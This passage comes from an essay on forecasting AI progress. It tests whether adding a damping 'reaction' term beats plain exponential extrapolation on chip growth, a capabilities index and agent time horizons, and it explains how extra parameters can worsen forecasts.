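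Epidemiologists could check their assumptions against hundreds of regions, repeated waves and daily counts. Climate modelers have decades of opinion polls and emissions data. AI forecasters have about four years of serious opposition to learn from, so they can use the same model structures but can't be very confident in the values they put into them.

### Beating the straight line

Any model of reactions should have to outperform plain extrapolation on forecasts whose results are known. The fair procedure is to go back to a past date, give both methods only the data available then, and compare their forecasts with what happened. For quantities that grow exponentially, the natural measure of error is the size of ln(forecast ÷ outcome), which treats a forecast twice too high and one twice too low as equally wrong. Skill is then:

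skill = 1 − (average error of the reaction model ÷ average error of the plain line)

The table shows the results of applying the illustrative feedback model to the three resolved AI forecasts, with growth cut by a fifth from the start. A positive score means adding feedback improved the forecast.

| Forecast | Outcome | Plain line | With the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's growth in AI chips | 2.6-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.95-fold |
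| Epoch Capabilities Index, mid-November 2026 | 174 | 168 | 167.5 |
| Longest time horizon, November 2026 | 27 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |

The reaction model does worse than the line every time. For the two exponential quantities its skill is about −0.4, meaning its average error is about 40% larger than the line's. This was predictable, because all three plain forecasts were already too low and a damping reaction can only lower them further.

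The result counts against assuming immediate damping, but it doesn't test for a reaction that starts in the third year. Over horizons this short, a model with that delay gives the same forecasts as the line and scores exactly zero. Testing it requires forecasts that run longer than the delay.

Extra parameters can make forecasts worse even when the reaction is real. A flexible model fits past noise along with the past trend, then projects the noise forward. In ordinary regression, with n data points and p fitted parameters, the expected squared error on new data of the same kind is roughly:

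(leftover variance) × (1 + p/n)

Epoch AI's line through record-setting reasoning models has 13 data points. A straight line has two parameters, so its expected squared prediction error is the leftover variance times 15/13. Modeling a reaction adds three parameters (its strength, rate of fading and starting date), which raises the factor to 18/13. The reaction would have to remove a sixth of the leftover variance just to break even, and more when the forecast extrapolates beyond the data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) raises a related choice between predicting a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, and first predicting a general measure of ability and then the score from that. The intermediate step helps only if it reduces the forecast's error by more than it adds.

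Forecasters can limit the damage by taking parameters such as expiry dates and construction times from outside the series they are forecasting, and by fitting as few parameters as possible. They can also blend the two forecasts, giving the reaction model a small weight until its results justify a larger one. Sarma and colleagues argue that institutions independent of the companies being forecast should make such comparisons, since a laboratory, a chip seller and an advocate of tighter rules would each gain from a different value of ab/d.
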